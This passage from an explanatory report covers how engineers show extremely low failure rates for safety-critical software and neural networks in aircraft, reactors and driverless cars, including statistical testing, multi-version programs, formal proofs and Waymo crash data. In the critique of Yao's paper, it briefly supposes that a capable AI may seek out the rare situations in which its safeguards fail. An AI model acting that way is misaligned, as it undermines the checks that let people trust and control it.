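A 90% prior cuts the testing to a quarter, much as it cut the fatality-free driving required in Zhao and colleagues' example from 275 million miles to 69 million. But the remaining 750 million hours would still take one machine about 86,000 years, and would raise confidence only from 90% to 95%. With a 95% prior, no testing is necessary, because the assessor has assumed the conclusion. It is difficult to justify 90% confidence in a rate of 10⁻¹¹ before testing. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on a simple safety subsystem that doesn't use machine learning, so that engineers can check it by conventional methods.

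Prior evidence is more useful for modest claims. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an expert is 99% confident that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 2,000. The remaining 1% of doubt includes the possibility that the system always fails, so a cautious engineer should assume a failure probability of about 1%. After 50 successful demands, the cautious figure falls to 0.06%, because a system that usually failed would have done so by then.

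However, no amount of testing can ever justify a figure better than the expert's original one in 2,000, unless the expert thinks the program might contain no faults at all. Enough successful tests can then make the expert nearly certain that it has none, even if that seemed unlikely at first. This reasoning suits a short program that engineers have largely proved correct, but it is hard to apply to a neural network that is known to make mistakes.

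A belief that the software may be fault-free can also justify introducing an aircraft gradually. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) suggests that certification needs to establish confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. Their safe operation then supports confidence in the next six months, when the fleet is larger. This is a reasonable description of how trust in an aircraft grows, but it means that some of the evidence comes from flights already carrying passengers.

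Recent work shows that these methods can easily mislead. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that if successive tests may resemble one another, a longer run of successes can eventually reduce confidence. A very long run could mean that the tests were all alike. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) found that records that count failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers can make a system look safer than it is, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

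### Why several versions do not solve the problem

If engineers cannot show that one program is reliable enough, they could have separate teams write three versions and use the majority output. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent. At least two would then fail on the same run with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹², or about 10⁻⁸ per hour at one run a second. If all three always failed on the same inputs, the rate would be 0.0036 per hour, more than 300,000 times as high.

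Engineers cannot confirm by testing the versions together that they fail independently. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independence would put joint failures at roughly 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the true rate were 10⁻⁷, a century of testing would still have about a 92% chance of producing no joint failures, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can disprove independence in unreliable programs but cannot establish it in extremely reliable ones.

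*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) disproved, for one set of programs, the assumption that separately written versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions from the same specification, and each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million realistic inputs. On average a version failed on 0.07% of inputs, but versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Other experiments confirmed this.

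Versions written by programmers who never copied each other can still fail together, because some inputs are harder than others. If 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else, each version fails on one input in 1,000. Two versions fail together on one in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate expected if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini accept that using several versions improves reliability, but by much less than multiplying the probabilities suggests.

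Language models make it easy to write many versions of a program. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus have already repeated the 1986 experiment with programs that several models wrote from the original specification, as Shape of Code's *reliability via n version programming* (2026) describes. A 2025 comparison of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues gives reason to expect shared mistakes. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each question has three wrong options, chance would give about 33%. The more accurate models also tended to share more errors, even when different companies had built them. Asking a second model to check the first is still useful, but multiplying their error rates would probably underestimate how often both are wrong.

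### Fast tests of systems that rarely act

Butler and Finelli's argument depends on how often the program acts. If a system receives K inputs an hour, each test takes R hours, and the permitted failure probability over t hours is P, the expected test time is about RKt/P. For a limit of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours and a tenth of a second per test, the results are:

| How often the system acts | Expected test time |
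| --- | --- |
| 10 times a second | 1.14 million years |
| once a minute | 1,900 years |
| once an hour | 32 years |
| once a day | 1.3 years |
| once a month | 16 days |

The NASA researchers thought that this exception would rarely help. A flight-control program must act many times a second, and systems that act less often usually take longer to compute each answer. The exception is more useful for a reactor's protection system, which may face one demand a year. To support the British limit of 10⁻⁴ per demand with 95% confidence, engineers need 30,000 successful tests, which would take about three weeks at one minute each.

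Computers have also become much cheaper. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that engineers could now run very long tests on simulated hardware. If 10,000 computers each ran a flight program 1,000 times faster than real time, they would complete 10¹⁰ hours of testing in six weeks. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a fixed ceiling such as 10⁻⁴, saying that the limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can afford.

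With that much computing power, the realism of the simulation becomes a bigger obstacle than the number of tests. Suppose a certain kind of icing occurs once in ten million flight hours and always makes the program fail. If the simulation omits it, the program could complete 10¹⁰ simulated hours without a failure, yet fail in real flight at 100 times the permitted rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. To support a claim of such a low rate, the simulation has to include events so rare that engineers may never have recorded one.

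The testers also need a way to judge each response. This is fairly easy for a reactor shutdown system, because they know which fault they simulated and how soon the system should respond. It is harder for a monitor that can override a driverless car. Salako and Muhammad point out that if the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, and they may be wrong. For an open-ended task such as giving legal advice, even experts may disagree about whether an answer was a failure.

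### Proof instead of testing

A formal proof can cover every possible input, so engineers don't have to wait for a rare one to appear. They write the required behaviour as a mathematical statement, called the specification, and prove that the program always satisfies it. A small checking program can confirm each step of the proof. AI has made this much easier because a language model can write long proofs, and engineers don't have to trust the model since the checker rejects any invalid step.

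In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini raised two objections to relying on proofs. The first, that a proof may contain mistakes, matters much less now that computers can check proofs. The second is that a proof concerns a mathematical description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real world. For example, the 737 MAX's MCAS software met its requirements, so a correct proof of this would not have prevented either crash.

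Engineers cannot write a full specification for perception. For a program that sorts a list, they can state precisely that the output must contain the same items in order. No one can give an equally precise rule, in terms of pixel values, for which images show a pedestrian. Engineers can prove narrower properties, such as that a tiny change to any pixel will not change the network's answer for a given image, but a network can have this property and still give the wrong answer.

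The best-known success involves ACAS Xu, a system that tells drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its designers had calculated the best advice for each situation and stored it in a very large table, and researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace the table. Each network has 300 artificial neurons and takes five numbers as input, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. In 2017 Katz and colleagues used the Reluplex algorithm to prove several properties of these networks. One was that a network's score for "no turn needed" stays within a set bound when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Some proofs took hours or days. The algorithm also found an input that made one network break a desired rule, which random testing could easily have missed.

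These proofs were possible because the networks are small and each input has a physical meaning, so engineers could write the rules as inequalities. The proofs do not show that the advice prevents every collision, or that the sensors measure distance correctly. A network that uses camera images would need a much larger proof and a specification that no one has written.

### Does a small error tolerance make checking impossible?

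*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that safety checks on capable AI are computationally intractable even if a small error rate is allowed. It also claims that a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ falls "squarely within this intractable region" for any sufficiently complex system, but its proof does not support this.

Yao starts with a logical formula that has m true-or-false variables and imagines an AI system that takes those variables as input and acts unsafely exactly when the formula is false. The system is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2ᵐ inputs. Checking this is a coNP-complete problem, and no known method solves such problems quickly in every case. Even one unsafe input makes the error rate at least 2⁻ᵐ, so any tolerance below 2⁻ᵐ requires the checker to tell a perfect system from one with a single unsafe input.

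The result covers only tolerances below 2⁻ᵐ, a threshold that shrinks as the number of variables, m, grows. With 30 variables, the threshold is already slightly below 10⁻⁹, so the proof does not apply to a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ for systems of that size or larger. Systems with 29 or fewer variables have at most 537 million possible inputs, and a computer that checks 1,000 a second can try them all in about six days.

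Engineers don't need to distinguish an error rate of exactly 10⁻⁹ from one very slightly higher, though a different construction could show that doing so is hard. They can aim for a rate well below the limit and use random tests to rule out one above it. By the rule of three, that takes three billion successful tests, however many variables the system has. This is a lot of testing, and it still requires realistic inputs and a reliable way to judge the results, but the work does not grow exponentially with the size of the system.

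Yao also offers a theorem that extends impossibility results from perfect safety to every positive tolerance. One step assumes that every system meeting a loose tolerance also meets a stricter one, when the reverse is true. If the theorem were right, a randomly chosen system would have no chance of meeting any tolerance. But in Yao's own experiment, 0.372% of 50,000 random systems had a hazard probability below 1%.

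Yao defends worst-case analysis on the grounds that a capable AI may seek out the rare situations in which its safeguards fail. That is a good reason not to rely on random tests alone, because the inputs would no longer be random. But the hardness result concerns the worst system a checker might face, which is different from the worst input to a particular system. Katz and colleagues proved that checking networks of the ACAS Xu kind is also intractable in the worst case, yet they were able to check the ACAS Xu networks themselves. Designers can choose systems that are easier to check, as long as they can state what the system must never do.

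## From a safety target to an error rate for a neural network on an aircraft

No one can write a full specification for a network that reads camera images, but engineers can still set a limit on how often it may be wrong. Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, derives such a limit for a network that detects "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis. The network may miss the sign in as many as one image in ten, because the system takes a vote over 12 images of each sign. The calculation assumes the 12 results are independent, though Pai acknowledges they are not.

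### From flight hours to images

Pai adapts the system from a 2024 case study by Dmitriev and colleagues. A forward-facing camera sends images to the network, which checks each one for a No Entry sign. If it detects the sign in enough images, the system warns the pilots that they are about to enter a prohibited area, such as a one-way taxiway or a service road.

Pilots already look for these signs, and the warning is there in case they are distracted. A faulty warning therefore counts as a minor failure condition, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The system can also apply the brakes, but Pai leaves that function out. If the aircraft relied on automatic braking, a failure could have worse effects and the limit would be stricter.

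The limit per flight hour becomes a limit per image in five steps:

1. The warning may malfunction at most once in 1,000 flight hours, from all causes together.
2. A fault tree allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs that the network fails to detect. For an assumed flight of four hours, that is 10⁻⁴ per hour, a tenth of the total.
3. An average flight passes two No Entry signs, so Pai halves the allotment to 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai states this figure per taxi operation, but it works as a limit per sign: the system may overlook one sign in 5,000.
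4. The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of 12 images, in any order. It overlooks the sign if the network misses it in seven or more.
5. To keep overlooked signs within the allotment, the network may miss the sign in at most 10% of images.

The number of images depends on how quickly the aircraft can stop. Pai assumes a top taxiing speed of 30 knots, a pilot who takes three seconds to react, and a sign that the network must detect from no more than 85 metres away. The aircraft covers about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while it brakes. That leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, for the network to find the sign, so capturing twelve images in that time requires about ten a second.

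The last step uses the binomial formula. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, and the misses are independent, the chance of overlooking the sign is

P = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images are misses. There are 792 ways to choose seven. With p = 0.1, the term for exactly seven misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, and all six terms add up to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵. The system would overlook one sign in 20,000, a quarter of the permitted rate. The miss rate could rise to about 12.4% before P reached 2 × 10⁻⁴, so a requirement of 10% leaves some margin.

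The permitted miss rate also depends on the voting rule. The network could miss about 17% of images if five detections were enough, but only about 8% if the system needed seven. Requiring only one detection would allow the highest miss rate, but false alarms would become common. Suppose the network wrongly sees a sign in 1% of images that show none, and these errors are independent. If one detection were enough, 11% of 12-image sequences would trigger a false alarm. If six were needed, about one in a billion would. Pai doesn't calculate false alarms and assumes that nothing else in view looks like a No Entry sign, but accepts that the requirements are too optimistic until they cover such errors.

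### What happens when the misses come together

Because the system overlooks a sign only after at least seven misses, P falls roughly with the seventh power of p. Cutting the miss rate from 10% to 2% divides P by about 54,000, to 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. In theory, a network that is right about 98% of images could therefore meet a limit of one overlooked sign in a billion. The National Academies compared a 3% error rate on ImageNet with 10⁻⁹, which is 30 million times smaller. At a 3% miss rate, P would be 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, or 15 times the limit.

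This improvement requires misses in different images to be independent. The 12 images come from little more than a second of taxiing, so glare, snow on the sign or dirt on the lens will usually affect all of them. Suppose the network misses one sign in 1,000 in all 12 images and always detects the rest. Its miss rate per image is 0.1%, a hundredth of the rate Pai allows, but it still overlooks one sign in 1,000, five times the allotment. No voting rule can correct this, because the network doesn't detect that sign in any of the 12 images.

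The system can overlook too many signs even if the network doesn't miss every image in a given condition. Suppose that 1% of signs stand in front of a low sun, where the network misses 60% of images, and that it misses 5% of images elsewhere. Its overall miss rate is about 5.6%, well within the requirement. If the misses were independent across all images, the system would overlook about one sign in a million. Instead, it overlooks two-thirds of the signs in front of the sun, or about one sign in 150 overall, which is 33 times the allotment.

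Pai defends the assumption by arguing that the binomial formula only sets the requirements, and that engineers must check the finished system on realistic sequences of related images. The requirements still include the original limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴, so the network in the low-sun example would pass the per-image test but fail the per-sign test. This is a good defence provided that someone runs the per-sign test.

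Pai also argues, less convincingly, that the requirements meet the safety target "by construction" because random errors lie between perfect behaviour and constant failure. The low-sun network also lies between those extremes, and it meets the per-image requirement while missing the safety target. A team training a network can use the 10% figure as a rough guide to how good the network has to be, but meeting it does not show that the warning system is safe enough.

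### How many images or signs to test

A network's error rate on test images differs somewhat from its true error rate in use. To limit the difference, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the number of independent samples needed:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable difference between the measured and true rates, and δ is the allowed chance that the difference is larger. Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the margin between 10% and 12.4%, and δ to 0.001. These values require 26,393 test images. If the network misses 10% of them, its true miss rate is very unlikely to exceed 11.2%.

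The inequality holds for any distribution of errors, which makes it pessimistic. Pai notes that a normal approximation could give a smaller sample, and with the same settings it gives about 6,800. Both methods require images that are independent and representative of the airports where the aircraft will taxi, so 12 images of one sign do not count as 12 samples. With one image per sign and two signs per flight, testers would need about 13,000 flights to collect the larger sample. Using all 12 images of each sign would give the same number of images in 1,100 flights, but the guarantee would no longer apply.

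Testers could instead count overlooked signs. By the rule of three, 15,000 encounters with no overlooked sign would support the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence. That takes about 7,500 flights and requires no assumption about how the images of one sign are related, although the encounters must still be independent and typical. To have a good chance of passing, the network would have to be better than the limit, since even a network that overlooked one sign in 20,000, a quarter of the limit, would fail about half the time.

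Testing signs directly is practical here only because the failure condition is minor. For stricter limits, the two approaches diverge:

| Permitted share of overlooked signs | Permitted miss rate per image, if misses are independent | Encounters needed without an overlooked sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 12.4% | 15,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 5.5% | 3 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 2.0% | 3 billion |

If each flight passed two signs, the world's airlines would take about 39 years to pass three billion signs at the 2025 number of flights. An engineer could measure a 2% miss rate in an afternoon but could not confirm the independence needed to get from 2% to 10⁻⁹. Butler and Finelli described the same difficulty for multiple versions of a program.

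Pai's system is a single channel, so the failure of any element disables the whole system. Pai regards this as the weakest arrangement and therefore expects its requirements to be stricter than those for a design with backups. Voting over images adds little protection against shared causes of failure, because every image passes through the same lens into the same network. A better design would add a source of information that does not fail along with the camera. For example, the aircraft could also compare its satellite position with an airport map. Glare would not affect this check, and although the map might be out of date, that fault would have little to do with glare.

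### What European and American regulators are preparing to accept

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how much people are involved. At Level 1 the AI assists a person, at Level 2 it can make decisions or act under human oversight, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention. Pai's warning would be Level 1, and automatic braking under the pilots' supervision would probably be Level 2.

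EASA (2026) wrote in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that the evidence for an AI system needs a clear link to the aviation safety assessment. Pai's method is meant to supply that link. According to Pai, EASA's 2024 guidance does not explain how to derive a model's performance requirements from a safety target.

EASA also warned that people may trust an AI system too much, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. A failure of the sign detector is minor only because the pilots are looking for signs too. If they relied on the warning and looked less carefully, a missed sign would become more dangerous and the limit of 10⁻³ might no longer be appropriate. Boeing's classification of MCAS also depended on an assumption about what pilots would do.

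EASA proposed its first rules for AI in November 2025. They cover Levels 1 and 2, and include both supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data (Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*). The proposal also allows for "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas", according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025).

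*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. Meanwhile, EASA has used its guidance in individual certification projects through special conditions, requirements written for a design that the existing rules do not cover.

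In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance for more ambitious uses, adding Level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. It asked for comments by 12 August. Some of the operations the draft covers would have no person present.

The FAA's roadmap for AI safety separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. According to the roadmap, as quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, learning systems may adapt in ways that weaken "their original safety profile". A test of 15,000 signs would be weak evidence of the safety of a network that had since retrained itself. The FAA favours an incremental approach, and its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that safety assurance for such systems cannot rely on traditional design methods.

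American and European regulators do not yet agree on a replacement. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025) describes their policies and verification methods as complementary but different, and discusses whether to merge them or find ways to work with both.

A joint standard could bring them closer. In 2019, SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation electronics, formed a committee that includes manufacturers, regulators and universities. Its main document, ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, will cover how to develop and assure aircraft systems that contain machine learning. Pai's work has contributed to the committee's discussions.

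The standard is still a draft. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, now gives a target of 31 December 2026. Separate reports on worked examples and reinforcement learning should follow in June 2027. Until the standard is published, a manufacturer has to negotiate much of its case with the regulator project by project.

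### PilotEye and the first certificate

The best-known candidate for certification is PilotEye, a camera system that warns pilots of birds, gliders, parachutes and other hazards that may not appear on their instruments. Its developer, the Swiss company Daedalean, applied to the FAA and EASA together. PilotEye's neural networks are fixed after training and supplement existing ways of avoiding traffic. In late 2025, *Daedalean PilotEye*, published by the American pilots' association AOPA, reported that no regulator had yet certified a safety-critical AI system for civil aviation.

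Daedalean wanted approval at development assurance level C, where tests of ordinary software must execute every statement. Processing a single image can execute nearly all the code of a typical image network, so passing such a test is very little evidence that the network recognises a glider.

By mid-2025 PilotEye had passed two of its four audits, and AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025) expected certification by the end of that year. Neither regulator appears to have announced a certificate since. Dubois suggests in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that Europe might approve a runway-overrun warning system before any traffic detector.

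PilotEye, like Pai's sign detector, performs worse as visibility falls. Daedalean has been working on adding infrared cameras and other sensors that depend less on visibility.

The defence manufacturer Destinus completed its purchase of Daedalean in January 2026, according to Aerospace Testing International's *Destinus completes $225m acquisition of AI avionics firm Daedalean* (2026). Destinus plans to use Daedalean's technology in uncrewed aircraft as well. Missing a glider could be much more serious with no pilot on board who might see it, so the permitted miss rate would have to be lower.

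## Driverless cars and crash rates measured against human drivers

Driverless cars have more publicly available safety data than any other machines that rely on neural networks to act in the physical world. Most of it comes from Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company and carries passengers in five US metropolitan areas. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It estimates that human drivers would have had more than five times as many crashes that injured someone over the same distance in the same areas.

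### How often people crash

Road crashes in the United States killed 39,254 people in 2024, or 1.19 for every 100 million miles driven, according to *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety. Another 1.68 million crashes injured people without killing anyone, or 0.51 per million miles. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives a lower early estimate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026, or one every 98 million miles.

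Human driving results in about one death per 100 million miles. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, 300 times aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for a single catastrophic failure condition. Matching human drivers is therefore a much easier target than meeting aviation's limit, but fatal crashes are still too rare for a small test fleet to measure their rate.

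In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to calculate how far driverless cars would have to drive to prove their safety. The cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher (RAND, *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, 2016). This is another application of the rule of three. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. At the 2026 death rate, the requirement rises to about 294 million miles.

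Proving a modest improvement takes far longer, because two similar crash rates are hard to tell apart. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) reports RAND's estimate that proving a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles, but argues that such estimates rely on bell-curve statistics that are inaccurate when crashes are few.

### Waymo's results

Waymo's researchers mostly study outcomes that are more common than deaths. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers did (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo's cars.

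Waymo has since extended the comparison to its full 271.3 million miles:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row is based on about three crashes, compared with 58 expected at the benchmark rate. With so few crashes, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

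The benchmark takes four steps to build:

1. Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and official mileage for the counties where the cars operate. They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways.
2. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless fleet's record covers only its own miles, so the second figure is the fair comparison.
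3. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, since dense districts have more crashes.
4. For injury crashes, they add an estimate of those that the police never hear about, 32% of the total.

Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is higher than the national figure of 0.51 but lower than the human benchmark of 3.77. Counting vehicles instead of crashes and adding unreported crashes raises the national figure to roughly 1.3. Most of the remaining gap probably reflects where Waymo drives, since the benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix. Without the correction for unreported injuries, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% below the benchmark.

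The improvement varies by type of crash. The intervals below account only for chance in Waymo's crash counts, not for errors in the benchmark.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| One vehicle alone | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–99% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
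| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69–91% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

Rear-end collisions now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and in most of them the driverless car is probably the one in front. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, analysed federal crash reports from all driverless car companies and found that, in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle. For human drivers the ratio is one to one.

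### Do the miles support a claim about deaths?

Waymo's total mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but the company accepts that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report them separately. Even with no deaths, the 95% upper bound on the death rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, slightly above the current national rate. A single death would raise the bound to about 1.75. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets because it includes freeways and country roads.

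Waymo may soon reach the necessary mileage. It had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), so it added roughly 100 million in the next six months. With one death, it would need about 465 million miles to show a death rate below the national one, and at that pace it would reach that total in about a year. If its true death rate were a fifth of the national rate, it would have about a 75% chance of reaching that mileage with no more than one death.

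Waymo's researchers also produced indirect evidence by reconstructing fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulating a Waymo car in place of one of the human drivers. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids some deadly human mistakes, but because people caused all of these crashes, the study could not test for mistakes that only the software would make.

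### Disputes over the comparison

Waymo's employees chose the method and wrote up the results, although the company publishes the underlying data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, published an outside check in July 2026. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police than human drivers did, and 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure for injury crashes.

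The results varied by city. Compared with human drivers, the crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports a 90% reduction for San Francisco, but that figure covers only injury crashes, includes later years and uses a benchmark weighted towards the busier districts.

IIHS had to judge which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported. Driverless car companies had to report even trivial contact for most of this period, and in 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than one mile an hour. IIHS counted 22% of 736 crashes across all companies as reportable. Jang used a language model to apply a similar written rule and counted 27% as reportable or possibly reportable. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, the 68% reduction would shrink to about 60%.

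Both analyses also depend on the companies' own crash descriptions. In about 18% of the crashes where the official form recorded an open airbag, Jang's model classified the crash as not reportable because the description did not mention the airbag.

Critics also point out that Waymo's cars often travel empty, so there are fewer people to hurt. Jang found that 52% of driverless cars in crashes had no passenger. Among the more serious crashes, someone was injured in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. Leaving out the empty cars raised the driverless figure to 44%, closing about two-fifths of the gap. Waymo has a strong reply, which is that its airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an open airbag have fallen by as much as injury crashes. Empty trips add traffic, but even if a Waymo car drove one empty mile for every mile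 with a passenger, it would have just over a third as many injury crashes per passenger trip as the human benchmark.

Another objection is that the average driver is a low standard, because the average includes drunk drivers, who were involved in crashes that caused 30% of US road deaths in 2024, and people in old cars without automatic braking. The reinsurance company Swiss Re addressed the second point in a study with Waymo, using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury than all drivers. Compared with drivers of newer cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Claims do not depend on police reports and are better evidence of who was responsible. But Waymo's staff took part in the research, so it is less independent than the IIHS study.

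None of this evidence transfers easily to other roads or companies. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and covers only cities without significant snowfall. It also does not adjust for the time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage in the same way, so IIHS could not calculate crash rates for them. An early study by Chen and Shladover (2024), *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, used human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco as its benchmark and found that driverless cars from Cruise, a rival company, crashed more often per mile than Waymo's.

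### How a car can be safer than its camera network

A car may rarely crash even if its network misreads a few images in every hundred, because an error usually has to last for some time before it does harm. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 miles an hour and its camera can first pick out a pedestrian at 80 metres. The car needs about 25 metres to react and stop, which leaves 55 metres, or about four seconds, to detect the pedestrian. At ten images a second, the network gets about 40 chances. If it misses the pedestrian for the whole first second, the car can still stop comfortably.

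As with the sign detector on a taxiing aircraft, looking repeatedly helps only if mistakes do not persist from one look to the next. Waymo's cars therefore also carry radar and laser sensors, which measure distance directly and work in the dark. The software can also leave a margin for error by slowing down near a parked van that might hide a child.

A driverless car can also stop, which puts it in what engineers call a safe state. Suppose its software encounters a situation it cannot handle once every 1,000 miles, and 999 times in 1,000 it detects the problem and stops safely. Dangerous failures then occur once in a million miles. An airliner in flight has no safe state, so its essential systems must keep working after a failure. A reactor is in between, because operators can shut it down within seconds but must then keep cooling it.

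Stopping in traffic still carries some risk. Waymo's figures include every crash in which another vehicle hits a stopped Waymo car. Waymo leaves out crashes between other vehicles that swerve around the stopped car without touching it, because police data would not list the untouched car either. Stopping also works less well when many cars do it at once. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo cars across the city stopped in the road, many waiting for remote staff to confirm what to do. The company suspended its service.

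### The same fault in every car

Waymo's cars share their software, so a flaw in one is usually a flaw in all of them, whereas one person's careless driving doesn't make other drivers more likely to do the same. In December 2025 the company recalled about 3,000 cars because they could drive past a school bus that had stopped to let children on or off. Austin's school district had reported 19 such cases since the start of the school year, several of them after Waymo changed the software to correct the problem.

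A systematic fault like this one may not show up in crash statistics. Nobody was hurt in the Austin cases, so they did not affect Waymo's injury rate, although each could have killed a child.

Reuters reported an earlier recall, in May 2025, of more than 1,200 Waymo cars after minor collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. Repeated observations do not prevent a collision if the software does not treat a chain across a driveway as an obstacle.

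Shared software also has an advantage, because a successful correction reaches the whole fleet within days, whereas no one can retrain every human driver after one makes a mistake.

### Two standards for two kinds of failure

Carmakers follow ISO 26262, an international standard for faults in a car's electronics and software. It grades each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the driver could prevent it. The grades run from A to D, the strictest. For D, the usual target is fewer than 10⁻⁸ random hardware failures per hour that could violate a given safety goal, such as "the car must not accelerate by itself".

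That is ten times looser than aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure condition, and cars are driven for far more hours in total than airliners fly. Americans drive about 110 billion hours a year, assuming an average speed of 30 miles an hour. If every vehicle only just met the target for one safety goal, about 1,100 such failures would occur each year, though many would hurt no one. The world's airlines fly about 77 million hours a year, so a failure condition that only just met the aviation limit would occur about once in 13 years.

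Removing the driver also changes how hazards are graded. A hazard may be given a lower grade because most drivers could brake or steer out of it. A driverless car has no driver to do this, so its designers have to treat such hazards as uncontrollable or build something else that can respond.

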